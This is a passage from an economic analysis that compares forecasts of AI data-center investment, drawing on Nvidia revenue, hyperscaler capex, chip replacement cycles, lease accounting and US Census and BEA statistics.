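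JLL's outlook has no US total, but its regional figures allow an estimate. JLL expects 97 GW worldwide, including 25 GW in Asia and the Pacific and 13 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which leaves 59 GW for the Americas. The United States has about 90 percent of capacity in the Americas, so its share would be about 53 GW, not far from McKinsey's 60 GW. Those 53 GW would cost up to $1.6 trillion.

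An older JLL figure is not the same kind of total, though it is easy to mistake for one. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) estimated that developing more than 100 GW of data centers in the United States and Canada between 2025 and 2030 would cost $1 trillion. Latitude Media repeated both numbers without saying what the money would buy.

The $1 trillion estimate almost certainly excludes IT equipment. For 100 GW, it works out to $10 million per megawatt, and JLL's average for the shell and core alone was $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025. The report also describes it as development that will need construction loans or permanent financing, which is how owners pay for buildings. Fitting out the 100 GW for AI at JLL's top price would add $2.5 trillion.

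JLL's 100 GW figure includes capacity that could "break ground or deliver" by 2030, so some of it would still be under construction at the end of that year. This probably explains why the figure is so much larger than the 59 GW that JLL's later outlook implies for all of the Americas.

JLL's forecast is also simpler than the others. It assumes that capacity in North America will keep growing by 20 percent a year, as the colocation market has since 2017. (Colocation companies rent out space in data centers that they own.) In mid-2025, only 2.3 percent of colocation space was vacant, and tenants had already leased 73 percent of the 8 GW under construction. This is good evidence for the forecast over the next few years, but such leases are little evidence about 2030.

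### How fast use will grow

All three forecasts compound a growth rate over several years, so a small change in the rate changes the total a lot. McKinsey's scenarios start from 44 GW of AI capacity in 2025 and correspond to growth of about 20, 29 and 40 percent a year. In the low scenario, the world keeps adding 13 GW a year, the same as in 2025. Raising growth from 29 to 40 percent a year adds $2.7 trillion to the world total.

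Nobody has a good way to choose among those rates, because past growth is a poor guide when the product keeps changing. McKinsey notes, for example, that running OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, cost six times as much as running the company's GPT-4o. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of questions would still have misjudged the computing needed if users moved from one model to the other.

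IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number* (2025) says McKinsey's main figure assumes that AI demand keeps its present momentum. McKinsey says demand depends on whether companies create real value with AI. According to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*, most AI applications still lose money, and business customers already worry about what they spend on tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Coding assistants and AI agents come closer to covering their costs.

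Forecasts of electricity use provide an independent check on McKinsey's capacity forecast. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says*. Electricity use would almost double, while McKinsey expects capacity to reach 220 GW, 2.7 times its 2025 level. At the 2025 ratio of electricity to capacity, 950 terawatt-hours would need only about 160 GW.

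Both forecasts can be right only if data centers use about 49 percent of their capacity on average in 2030, down from 68 percent now. The contrast is sharper for the United States, where McKinsey expects data centers to add 460 terawatt-hours of annual demand between 2023 and 2030, about as much as the agency expects the whole world to add between 2025 and 2030. The agency's figures fit JLL's forecast better, since JLL also expects world capacity to double.

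### When computing gets cheaper

Chips and software get more efficient every year. This lowers the capacity needed for a given amount of work, but it also makes computing cheaper, and people buy more of it. Whether total capacity falls or rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computation falls in step with efficiency and elasticity is constant, then:

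*Capacity needed = original capacity × (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)*

Suppose equipment in 2030 does twice as much work per watt as McKinsey assumed, and computation costs half as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more computation, but each gigawatt does double the work, so the world needs 29 percent less capacity. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much, and the capacity needed is unchanged. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and the world needs 41 percent more capacity.

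The table applies this to McKinsey's baseline, using a cost formula of $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion per gigawatt and a US share of 40 percent.

| Elasticity | AI capacity in 2030 | Added from 2025 | World cost | US cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 GW | 79 GW | $3.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 | 156 GW | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.5 | 221 GW | 190 GW | $7.4 trillion | $3.0 trillion |

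One unexpected doubling of efficiency is therefore enough to change spending by almost the full difference between McKinsey's low and high scenarios. Whether spending rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which none of these forecasters has published. Lee and Greenbaum face the same problem with the mix of chips that companies buy, because its effect on spending also depends on that elasticity.

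McKinsey in effect assumes an elasticity of about 1, as one would expect if customers had fixed budgets and spent the same amount whatever the price. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported cutting training costs by a factor of about 18 and inference costs by a factor of about 36 compared with GPT-4o. In a preliminary analysis, McKinsey concluded that more experimentation and training across the industry would probably offset such gains. This is a reasonable middle assumption, but it could be wrong.

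PwC treats chip efficiency less openly. Oxford Economics forecasts megawatts rather than computation, so a better chip increases the computation per megawatt without changing the cost per megawatt. PwC acknowledges that efficiency both reduces the servers needed for a task and creates new uses, and says that its figures for economic growth and digital adoption implicitly capture both effects. Readers therefore cannot change the efficiency assumption to see how it affects the estimate.

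So far, demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. Bain's *How can we meet AI's insatiable demand for compute power* (2025) estimates that AI's computing needs are growing more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Deloitte also expects demand to rise faster than chips improve. According to JLL, DeepSeek's results unsettled the data-center market in early 2025, but North American tenants still took up 2.2 GW of colocation space in the first half of the year, while developers completed only 1.6 GW.

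This evidence is weaker than it looks because tenants had signed many of those leases before DeepSeek published anything. More importantly, AI became more capable as it became cheaper. Better models attract users even when prices don't fall, so demand can grow quickly even if its price elasticity is below 1. If the models stopped improving while efficiency gains continued, the same customers might need fewer gigawatts.

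Timing also limits how much efficiency can change a total that ends in 2030. A company that learns in 2029 that it needs less capacity has already paid for most of the buildings opening that year, but it can still order fewer chips. PwC's slow-adoption scenario likewise assumes that operators cut back on GPUs before construction. Because machines are the largest part of a campus's cost, even a cut this late could remove much of the spending.

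## Estimates from chip sales

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators and reports its revenue every quarter, so some forecasters start with chip sales. They take a forecast of accelerator spending, work out how much power those chips need, and add the cost of the buildings and power supply.

Chip orders are firmer evidence than campus announcements, and chip sales cover every kind of buyer. Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The rest came from smaller cloud companies, other businesses and governments, which a count of hyperscaler budgets leaves out. But sales figures don't separate chips for new buildings from chips that replace old ones.

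### From Nvidia's revenue to $7.6 trillion

Lee and Greenbaum's $7.6 trillion total comes from this method. They work at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the bank's investment research arm. They started with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-center revenue as of March 3, 2026, and assumed that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on computing. They also assumed that every accelerator is a Rubin, the generation after the GB300, which costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. They put the cost of buildings at $15 million per megawatt and of new power at $2,500 per kilowatt.

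The table rebuilds the first and last years from those inputs.

| Step | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | $371 billion | $845 billion |
| All spending on computing | $494 billion | $1,127 billion |
| Accelerators, at $80,500 each | 6.1 million | 14.0 million |
| IT load, at 3,000 watts each | 18.4 GW | 42.0 GW |
| Share that needs new space | 85% | 70% |
| Buildings, at $15 million per MW | $235 billion | $441 billion |
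| New power, at $2,500 per kW | $39 billion | $74 billion |
| Total | $768 billion | $1,642 billion |
| Published total | $765 billion | $1,636 billion |

The results are within half a percent of the published totals only if the building and power prices apply to IT load. Lee and Greenbaum also list a PUE of 1.2 among their inputs. Multiplying by it would add about $0.5 trillion to the six-year total, so they either left it out of these two steps or offset it elsewhere.

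The machines cost $26.8 million per megawatt of IT load ($80,500 divided by 3,000 watts). With $15 million for the building and $2.5 million for power, the full cost is about $44 million per megawatt, or $44 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Applying the PUE to buildings and power would raise the total to $48 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, which excludes power plants, is higher at $49 billion, mainly because he allows more for machines.

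One of Nvidia's projects supports the figure of 3,000 watts per GPU. The company has secured 4.25 GW of capacity for OpenAI at a campus in Portsmouth and expects each generation of its equipment there to include about 1.5 million GPUs. That is about 2,800 watts per GPU.

The six-year total of $7.6 trillion falls to $7.0 trillion if the building cost is $11 million per megawatt and rises to $8.2 trillion if it is $19 million. The sales forecast matters most because computing accounts for $5.1 trillion of the total. The 5 percent growth in 2031 appears to be Lee and Greenbaum's own assumption rather than Wall Street's.

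### Sales have outrun the March estimates

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast its revenue a full year ahead for the first time. It expected growth of about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 and so nearly matches calendar 2027. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the forecast was $100 billion above what analysts expected. In November the company raised its growth forecast to 75 percent, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

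Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $75 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, $89 billion in the second and, according to its results, $107.6 billion in the third. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion in the fourth quarter. If data centers keep their share of sales, its data-center revenue for the year will be about $390 billion, slightly above the $371 billion in the Goldman Sachs model. Growth of 75 percent would then bring fiscal 2028 to nearly $690 billion, well above the $496 billion that the March estimates imply for 2027.

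If Nvidia still receives 75 percent of computing spending and everything else grows in proportion, the world would spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027. In the original model, spending doesn't reach that level until 2029. Keeping the model's growth rates after 2027 gives about $10.3 trillion for 2026–2031 instead of $7.6 trillion.

That estimate is probably too high, because some of the extra revenue comes from higher prices. Memory has become much more expensive, and Nvidia's price increases take effect in early 2027. If the extra revenue adds no gigawatts of capacity, the cost of buildings and power stays the same and the total is about $9.4 trillion.

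Nvidia also sells more equipment for each gigawatt. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the company's potential revenue per gigawatt was about $18 billion with Hopper chips and $25 billion with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. With Vera Rubin it is $40 billion, because the system includes more processors and networking. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, put the full cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion.

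A buyer who moves from Blackwell to the full Vera Rubin system therefore pays Nvidia 60 percent more for the same power. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the $5.1 trillion that Lee and Greenbaum allot to computing would equip 127 GW instead of 190 GW. Fewer buildings would be needed, and Lee and Greenbaum's total would fall to about $6.8 trillion. The $40 billion assumes that customers buy everything Nvidia offers, so its actual revenue per gigawatt is probably lower. Still, the increase makes chip sales a better guide to spending than to capacity.

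Nvidia has an interest in high forecasts, but it has also committed its own money. It had $390 billion of supply commitments in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If all of that pays for parts and production, and Nvidia keeps the gross margin of 72 to 73 percent it expects, the resulting products would sell for about $1.4 trillion. Some of the agreements run to the end of the decade, so the $1.4 trillion is not a forecast for the next year or two.

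Demand for Nvidia's chips is less independent of Nvidia than the supply contracts suggest. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in AI developers, and it guarantees part of the revenue of some smaller cloud companies so that they can borrow. It expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports with its own balance sheet. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing. The equipment is real, and a total based on chip sales counts it once, whoever paid for it. But if investors lost confidence in those developers, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its investments.

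### Forecasts for 2030

Dell'Oro forecasts sales of data-center equipment by type and by customer. It covers servers, storage, networks and physical infrastructure in data centers of every kind worldwide. Its forecasts have risen quickly:

| Published | Annual spending forecast |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | $1.2 trillion by 2029 |
| January 2026 | $1.7 trillion by 2030 |
| August 2026 | More than $3 trillion by 2030 |

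The first figure comes from Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025). Another year of growth at 21 percent would have brought that figure to about $1.5 trillion in 2030, so the firm has roughly doubled its forecast within a year. The January forecast, reported by Business Journal Daily, also put 2026 spending at nearly $1 trillion. If spending grows steadily from $1 trillion in 2026, the total for 2026–2030 is $6.6 trillion if it reaches $1.7 trillion in 2030, or $9.3 trillion if it reaches $3 trillion.

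Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* attributes the latest increase to higher spending plans at the hyperscalers, higher projections of power capacity, and higher commodity costs. Because it draws on the hyperscalers' spending plans, the forecast is not independent of company budgets. Some of the increase also pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. Memory and storage prices had already pushed up server costs in early 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026).

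Nvidia's own projection for 2030 is higher still. Its executives told investors in November 2025 that the industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2025), and they repeated the range in May 2026. Analysts that month expected hyperscalers to spend $1.03 trillion in 2028, according to Mindplex's *Nvidia CEO's $4 Trillion AI Spending Forecast*. By August, Kress was citing an expected $1.3 trillion for the top five hyperscalers in 2027 alone.

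The $3 trillion to $4 trillion range deserves less weight than Nvidia's forecast for next year because it has no published breakdown, it is further off, and suppliers' contracts cover only part of it. Still, it is more plausible than it was in 2025. Spending would have to grow from the $1.4 trillion implied for 2027 by 29 percent a year to reach $3 trillion in 2030, or by 42 percent a year to reach $4 trillion. Even the lower rate would be strong growth to sustain for three more years, and reaching $4 trillion would take a boom and enough electricity to power it.

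### New machines and replacements

Owners will spend some of this money replacing machines they already have. An accelerator's useful life ends when its owner would do better to replace it, which can happen long before the chip fails.

Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a server's cost as depreciation. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet used six years, Meta five and a half and Amazon five, according to Compute Law Blog. Meta's latest extension of its servers' accounting life was expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

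Asianet Newsable reports that the investor Michael Burry has accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation in this way to inflate their profits. If he is right, they will have to replace their machines sooner than their accounts imply. The accounts are poor evidence of how long the machines last, because a company can keep using a server after writing its value down to zero, or scrap it early and record a loss.

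In Lee and Greenbaum's calculation, the useful life of chips changes only depreciation, although they call it the most influential variable in cumulative investment. For 2026–2031, depreciation is $4.0 trillion if chips last three years and $2.2 trillion if they last seven, while capital spending on computing is $5.1 trillion in both cases. In an estimate based on chip sales, the forecast sets the number of chips bought. If chips have shorter lives, more of those purchases are replacements, which can often use existing buildings, so the total can be lower.

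The size of this effect depends on how much existing space the model already reuses. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions imply that about 45 GW of new machines will go into existing sites over the six years. McKinsey estimated the world's AI capacity at 44 GW in 2025. If machines last six years, then by the end of 2031 owners will have replaced everything installed through 2025, which frees almost exactly as much space as the model reuses. If machines last four years, owners will also have replaced those bought in 2026 and 2027, which frees another 43 GW. Reusing that extra space would save about $0.75 trillion on buildings and power.

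Owners would probably save less than that, because old buildings may not suit new machines. Lee and Greenbaum write that a Blackwell rack draws about 130 to 200 kW and that later designs will draw more than 500 kW. They add that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation. Replacing the machines could then require refitting the building, a cost that most estimates leave out.

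In estimates that start from planned capacity, a shorter life raises the total instead, because the forecaster has to add replacements separately.

### How long chips stay in use

Most of the evidence suggests that accelerators can remain useful for at least five or six years. Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity, according to Alpine Macro analysts quoted by Fortune (2025). Nvidia says that A100 chips it shipped six years earlier were also still running at full capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, reportedly plans to keep offering A100s through 2029, about nine years after their launch (Digital Citizen, *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*).

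Old chips stay useful because they can move to less demanding work. In the pattern theCUBE Research describes, a chip trains large models for its first two years, handles users' requests for the next two, and then runs non-urgent jobs for two more. Better software also helps, and can make an A100 two to three times faster than at launch, according to Alpine Macro.

Some evidence suggests much shorter lives. Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware reported that an unnamed Google architect expected data-center GPUs to last only one to three years, or longer if they were used less. This estimate concerns physical wear, which matters more when chips run at full load around the clock. But it comes from one person, and the A100s still in service are evidence against it.

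The reports of old chips in use are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only chips that are still running, and none gives the share that owners have scrapped. Nvidia and CoreWeave both benefit if lenders and customers believe that accelerators hold their value. The chips have also aged during a shortage of computing capacity. Lee and Greenbaum note that rental prices for A100s and H100s suggest lives of five to six years or more, but add that this may only reflect the shortage.

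Owners keep old chips running when chips are scarce, but a shortage of power gives them a reason to replace old chips, because new ones can do more with the same electricity. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the last Blackwell systems. Even a much smaller gain would be a strong reason to replace machines at a site that cannot get more power.

New machines cost about $28 million per megawatt at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. To earn 10 percent on machines that last six years, the owner needs roughly $6.4 million a year per megawatt. The old machines are already paid for, so replacing them is worthwhile if the new ones would bring in at least that much more each year than the old ones, after running costs. If the owner expects the new machines to last only three years, the required increase rises to about $11 million a year. Rapid progress therefore makes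 owners want new machines sooner, but it also makes them more reluctant to buy machines that will soon be out of date.

Four to six years is a reasonable range for how long machines stay in use in estimates to 2032. Three years is possible at sites where power is very scarce, but a national average that low would require owners to discard many machines that still earn money.

### Replacing $28 billion of machines

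Suppose an owner installs $28 billion of IT equipment in 2026, enough for a 1 GW campus at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, and replaces all of it for the same price at the end of its useful life.

| Useful life | Years of replacement | Spent through 2030 | Spent through 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2029 and 2032 | $56 billion | $84 billion |
| Four years | 2030 | $56 billion | $56 billion |
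| Six years | 2032 | $28 billion | $56 billion |

For a single campus, the cost does not change steadily with the replacement interval. Intervals of three and four years cost the same through 2030, and intervals of four and six years cost the same through 2032. Delaying a replacement from 2032 to 2033 lowers the total through 2032 by $28 billion.

The differences are smoother for an owner who adds another $28 billion of equipment for new capacity every year from 2026 on.

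| Useful life | Spent through 2030 | Of which replacements | Spent through 2032 | Of which replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $196 billion | $56 billion | $336 billion | $140 billion |
| Four years | $168 billion | $28 billion | $280 billion | $84 billion |
| Six years | $140 billion | None | $224 billion | $28 billion |

With a four-year life, replacements make up 17 percent of spending through 2030 and 30 percent through 2032.

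Van Nieuwerburgh's September total probably leaves out $0.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion of replacements if machines last six years, $1.8 trillion to $3.2 trillion if they last four, and $3.2 trillion to $5.6 trillion if they last three. These figures use his 4 percent annual price increase and cover only machines installed from 2025 on.

After 2032, replacing equipment could cost more than everything else. Nvidia expects the Portsmouth campus to go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices, each set of 1.5 million GPUs would cost about $120 billion, while the buildings would be a one-time cost of about $64 billion. If the owners bought a new set every five years, they would spend about $480 billion on four sets over the 20 years.

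An owner short of money can keep old machines for another year or two, which is much easier than stopping work on a half-finished building. Replacement spending is therefore likely to rise and fall with demand for AI. McKinsey's low scenario doesn't allow for this. If owners kept their machines for six years instead of four, nearly half of the scenario's roughly $1.1 trillion in replacement spending would come after 2030.

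## Company budgets and official spending statistics

Nvidia's biggest customers report their spending every quarter, and government agencies measure construction work and computer purchases across the country. These records cover money already spent, so they are a good check on the first years of a forecast. But company totals include a lot of spending on things other than US data centers, and each official series covers only some of the assets.

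### Capex from 2020 to 2027

Capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* also starts at $97 billion, so it probably covers the same five companies. In that series, spending dipped slightly to $154 billion in 2023, then grew 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. Reaching $800 billion in 2026 would take growth of about 92 percent.

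Results for the third quarter of 2026 are in line with that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles them for four of the companies, excluding Oracle. Microsoft's quarterly figure below is the $210 billion total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
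| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent 84 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. Oracle would have to spend $60 billion to $80 billion for the five-company total to reach $800 billion. Vanguard's consensus figure for 2026 is a little lower, at $777 billion.

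Guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, which would be a rise of 35 to 39 percent.

This spending is becoming harder to pay for. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion is partly due to a European fine and to building up an inventory of chips to sell, but most of the pressure on cash flow comes from capex. Spending at the 2027 level will therefore depend more on lenders and outside investors.

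### From company capex to US data centers

Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) reviewed the public data on the buildout in July. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, they use company capex to follow the trend but warn that the level of capex is hard to interpret.

The company budget totals are worldwide. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to spend more than half of its roughly $80 billion data-center budget for fiscal 2025 in the United States, and that most estimates place about half of the world's data-center capacity there. These figures suggest a US share of about half or more, but where a company spends in a given year can differ from where its existing sites are.

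The totals also include other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery equipment. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. That share covers everything the company has accumulated, and its current spending goes much more toward computing. In the third quarter, its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent, or 65 percent.

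As a rough estimate, removing 35 percent of Amazon's budget leaves about $720 billion of the five companies' $800 billion. The American part of that is $360 billion if they spend half of it in the United States, or about $525 billion at the 73 percent share that Xie and colleagues project for AI capacity. Both figures are likely to be a little high for these five companies, because some of the $720 billion still pays for offices and other things.

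Hyperscalers' budgets are too low to serve as estimates of national spending, because many other companies also buy or build data-center assets. Developers construct buildings that hyperscalers rent. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave buy their own accelerators, and utilities pay for substations and power plants. Customers other than hyperscalers provide almost half of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

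Company reports are more useful for showing what the money buys. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus has almost the same split, with 68 percent for IT equipment and 32 percent for buildings and power. The similarity supports his proportions, although Alphabet uses many chips it designed itself and its total depends on how many buildings it rents.

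### Counting a leased building once

Leases can make company capex too low or too high as a measure of investment in AI infrastructure. Soto and colleagues warn that hyperscalers' capex could increasingly understate this investment as they rent more of their space, because the developer pays for the building. Adding developers' spending corrects this only if the tenants' figures exclude the same buildings. Otherwise, those buildings are counted twice.

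Capex figures often cover different kinds of spending. US accounting rules distinguish finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, from operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon appears to include finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion guidance covers cash capex. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries", so its total seems to include some sites that other companies build. Soto and colleagues count only purchases of property and equipment. Analysts can therefore correctly report different capex totals for the same companies and quarter.

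Suppose a developer spends $13 billion on the buildings and power supply for a 1 GW campus. A hyperscaler leases the site for 15 years at an annual rent of 8 percent of the construction cost and fills it with $28 billion of its own machines. The campus costs $41 billion in total. The rent adds up to $15.6 billion, which repays the developer for its construction spending and provides a return. An analyst who adds the rent to the $41 billion counts the construction spending twice and gets $56.6 billion.

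Capex totals can also contain this double count. If the hyperscaler has a finance lease, it may report part of the building's value as its own capex when the lease begins. The developer has already reported the construction cost, perhaps a year or two earlier. Adding the two companies' capex over several years then counts part of the building twice, even though neither figure is labeled as rent. The safest rule is to count construction when the builder pays for it and machines when their owner buys them, and to leave out rent.

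Joint ventures create a similar problem. Meta owns a 20 percent stake in data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost a total of $41 billion. It has committed to pay its $8.2 billion share and will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. Meta's capex therefore excludes at least $32.8 billion of the cost. Fitzgerald does not know whether Meta's capex will include the $8.2 billion. If it does, adding Meta's capex to the projects' full cost counts that amount twice.

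Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley count of $1.1 trillion in hyperscaler leases that had not yet begun. It also reports $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. The $1.7 trillion counts some goods twice, because Nvidia commits to buy memory for its accelerators and hyperscalers commit to buy the accelerators that contain that memory.

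Purchase commitments are growing fast. Alphabet's rose from $707 billion in the quarter before Axios' report to $924 billion at the end of September. Its agreements cover several years and include energy, which is a running cost, and inventory, some of which it may sell to others. The commitments are good evidence that Alphabet expects to keep buying equipment, but most of the spending will be recorded as capex when the equipment arrives, so a forecast of future capex already includes it.

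### Forecasts from budgets and financing needs

Morgan Stanley's best-known forecast puts worldwide data-center investment at $2.9 trillion for 2025–2028. TechRadar breaks this down into $1.6 trillion for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for real estate, power and construction, with more than $900 billion of the total falling in 2028. Morgan Stanley's 2026 *AI Is Now a Macro Variable. Are You Positioned?* repeats the total but calls it "data center construction cost", which could suggest that it excludes chips and servers.

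The bank made the forecast to estimate how much outside money the buildout would need. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, it expected outside investors to provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion total, or at least $1.45 trillion. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market, would provide about $800 billion. Corporate bonds would add $200 billion, and structured finance, which packages claims on data-center income for sale to investors, another $150 billion. These three sources make up the debt, which covers about 40 percent of the total, and equity covers the rest. All of these amounts are part of the $2.9 trillion, not additional spending.

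Morgan Stanley expected private credit to fill over half of the financing gap, so the gap was less than $1.6 trillion. This implies that hyperscalers would pay between $1.3 trillion and $1.45 trillion from their own cash over four years. Their combined capex is on course to reach about $1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 alone, so the original forecast now looks low. The comparison is imperfect because their capex includes other assets and they borrow to pay for some of it.

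Morgan Stanley's newer capex forecast is also higher. Its brokerage, E*TRADE, gives nearly $800 billion in 2026 for the five largest US technology companies, about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. With the $416 billion that Vanguard shows for 2025, the four-year total is $3.8 trillion. This forecast covers all capex at five companies rather than worldwide data-center spending, so it doesn't formally replace the older $2.9 trillion forecast. But it has the five companies spending $1.4 trillion in 2028, while the older forecast had the whole world spending a little over $900 billion on data centers that year. The companies' capex includes warehouses, but those can't account for such a large difference.

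Moody's, the credit-rating agency, projects $3 trillion of data-center investment worldwide by 2030, according to Energy Central's *Moody's sees $3T in data center spending by 2030*. The total is close to Morgan Stanley's but covers two more years, so it implies slower spending. Moody's also examines long-term leases, which help show which projects can get financing. Lenders will finance even expensive buildings when a strong tenant has signed, and tenants increasingly share the risk of construction problems to get projects finished sooner.

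In the consensus forecast from Vanguard, annual spending reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. The sudden halt to growth is suspicious. Analysts may expect demand to level off, but consensus figures for distant years often come from only a few analysts, who carry forward their estimate for the last year they studied closely.

| Forecast | What it covers | Years | Total |
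|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Data centers worldwide | 2025–2028 | $2.9 trillion |
| E*TRADE | All capex of five companies, worldwide | 2026–2028 | About $3.4 trillion |
| Energy Central, citing Moody's | Data centers worldwide | To 2030 | $3 trillion |
| Vanguard | All hyperscaler capex, worldwide | 2026–2030 | About $5.4 trillion |

None of these is a US total. The two capex forecasts give a more recent view of spending, while the other two more closely match the relevant assets.

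### Construction spending

The Census Bureau publishes the most timely official figure, from a monthly survey of the value of construction work completed on private data centers, including materials, labor and contractors' costs. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reports an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9 percent from a year earlier. The rate rose for the 11th month in a row and exceeded $100 billion for the first time, well above the $85 billion pace that Downing reported in October.

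The bureau counts data centers as office buildings, and they now account for more than two-thirds of private office construction, up from 11 percent before the pandemic. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, said spending had risen by at least 8 percent in each of the past five months. He expects approved projects to support spending for "the next few quarters".

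The series excludes most data-center spending. Our World in Data lists land, maintenance, publicly owned projects and the computer equipment inside the buildings among the exclusions. The series covers all data centers, not only those for AI. Soto and colleagues value it mainly as an early signal, because owners finish buildings before they install the equipment.

Construction spending is still below the pace that the largest forecasts require. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 billion per gigawatt for the facility, the current $105.2 billion a year pays for about 9.6 GW of construction. The rising schedule that comes closest to his September total requires about 15 GW of construction in 2026. If spending keeps growing by 8 percent a month, it will reach that pace in about six months, but the required pace will be higher by then.

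### Investment in computers

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, measures business spending on computers and related equipment separately. *Private fixed investment* (2026) shows this spending rising from an annual rate of $186 billion at the end of 2024 to $326 billion at the end of 2025. BEA put growth over the year to the first quarter of 2026 at 73.3 percent, which brings the rate to about $386 billion.

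Growth has continued since then. In the first official estimate for the third quarter, computer investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, or about 8 percent within the quarter, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

The series includes every laptop and printer that businesses buy. To isolate data centers, Brandsaas and colleagues estimated a trend from 2015 to 2022, before the boom, and counted spending above it as data-center equipment. They then added spending on data-center buildings. Soto and colleagues caution that this method becomes less reliable over time, because ordinary computer purchases can depart from the old trend for reasons unrelated to AI.

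Subtracting ordinary purchases from total business spending on computers gives a simple estimate of recent US data-center investment. Businesses spent about $160 billion on computers in 2022, and by early 2026 they were spending at an annual rate of $386 billion. If ordinary purchases stayed at the 2022 level, data centers accounted for about $226 billion of that rate. Adding about $60 billion for buildings brings total data-center investment to roughly $285 billion a year. If ordinary purchases had grown to $190 billion, the total would be about $255 billion.

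The national accounts probably miss a lot of equipment. BEA records $271 billion of computer investment in 2025, including office computers, and data-center construction that year totaled roughly $45 billion. The sum, about $316 billion, is well below the five hyperscalers' capex of $416 billion. Part of the gap is capex on foreign sites and warehouses. But the computer series also leaves out servers that hyperscalers have assembled from parts they buy themselves, as well as communications equipment, a separate category that includes some of a data center's networking gear.

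### The project-level nowcast

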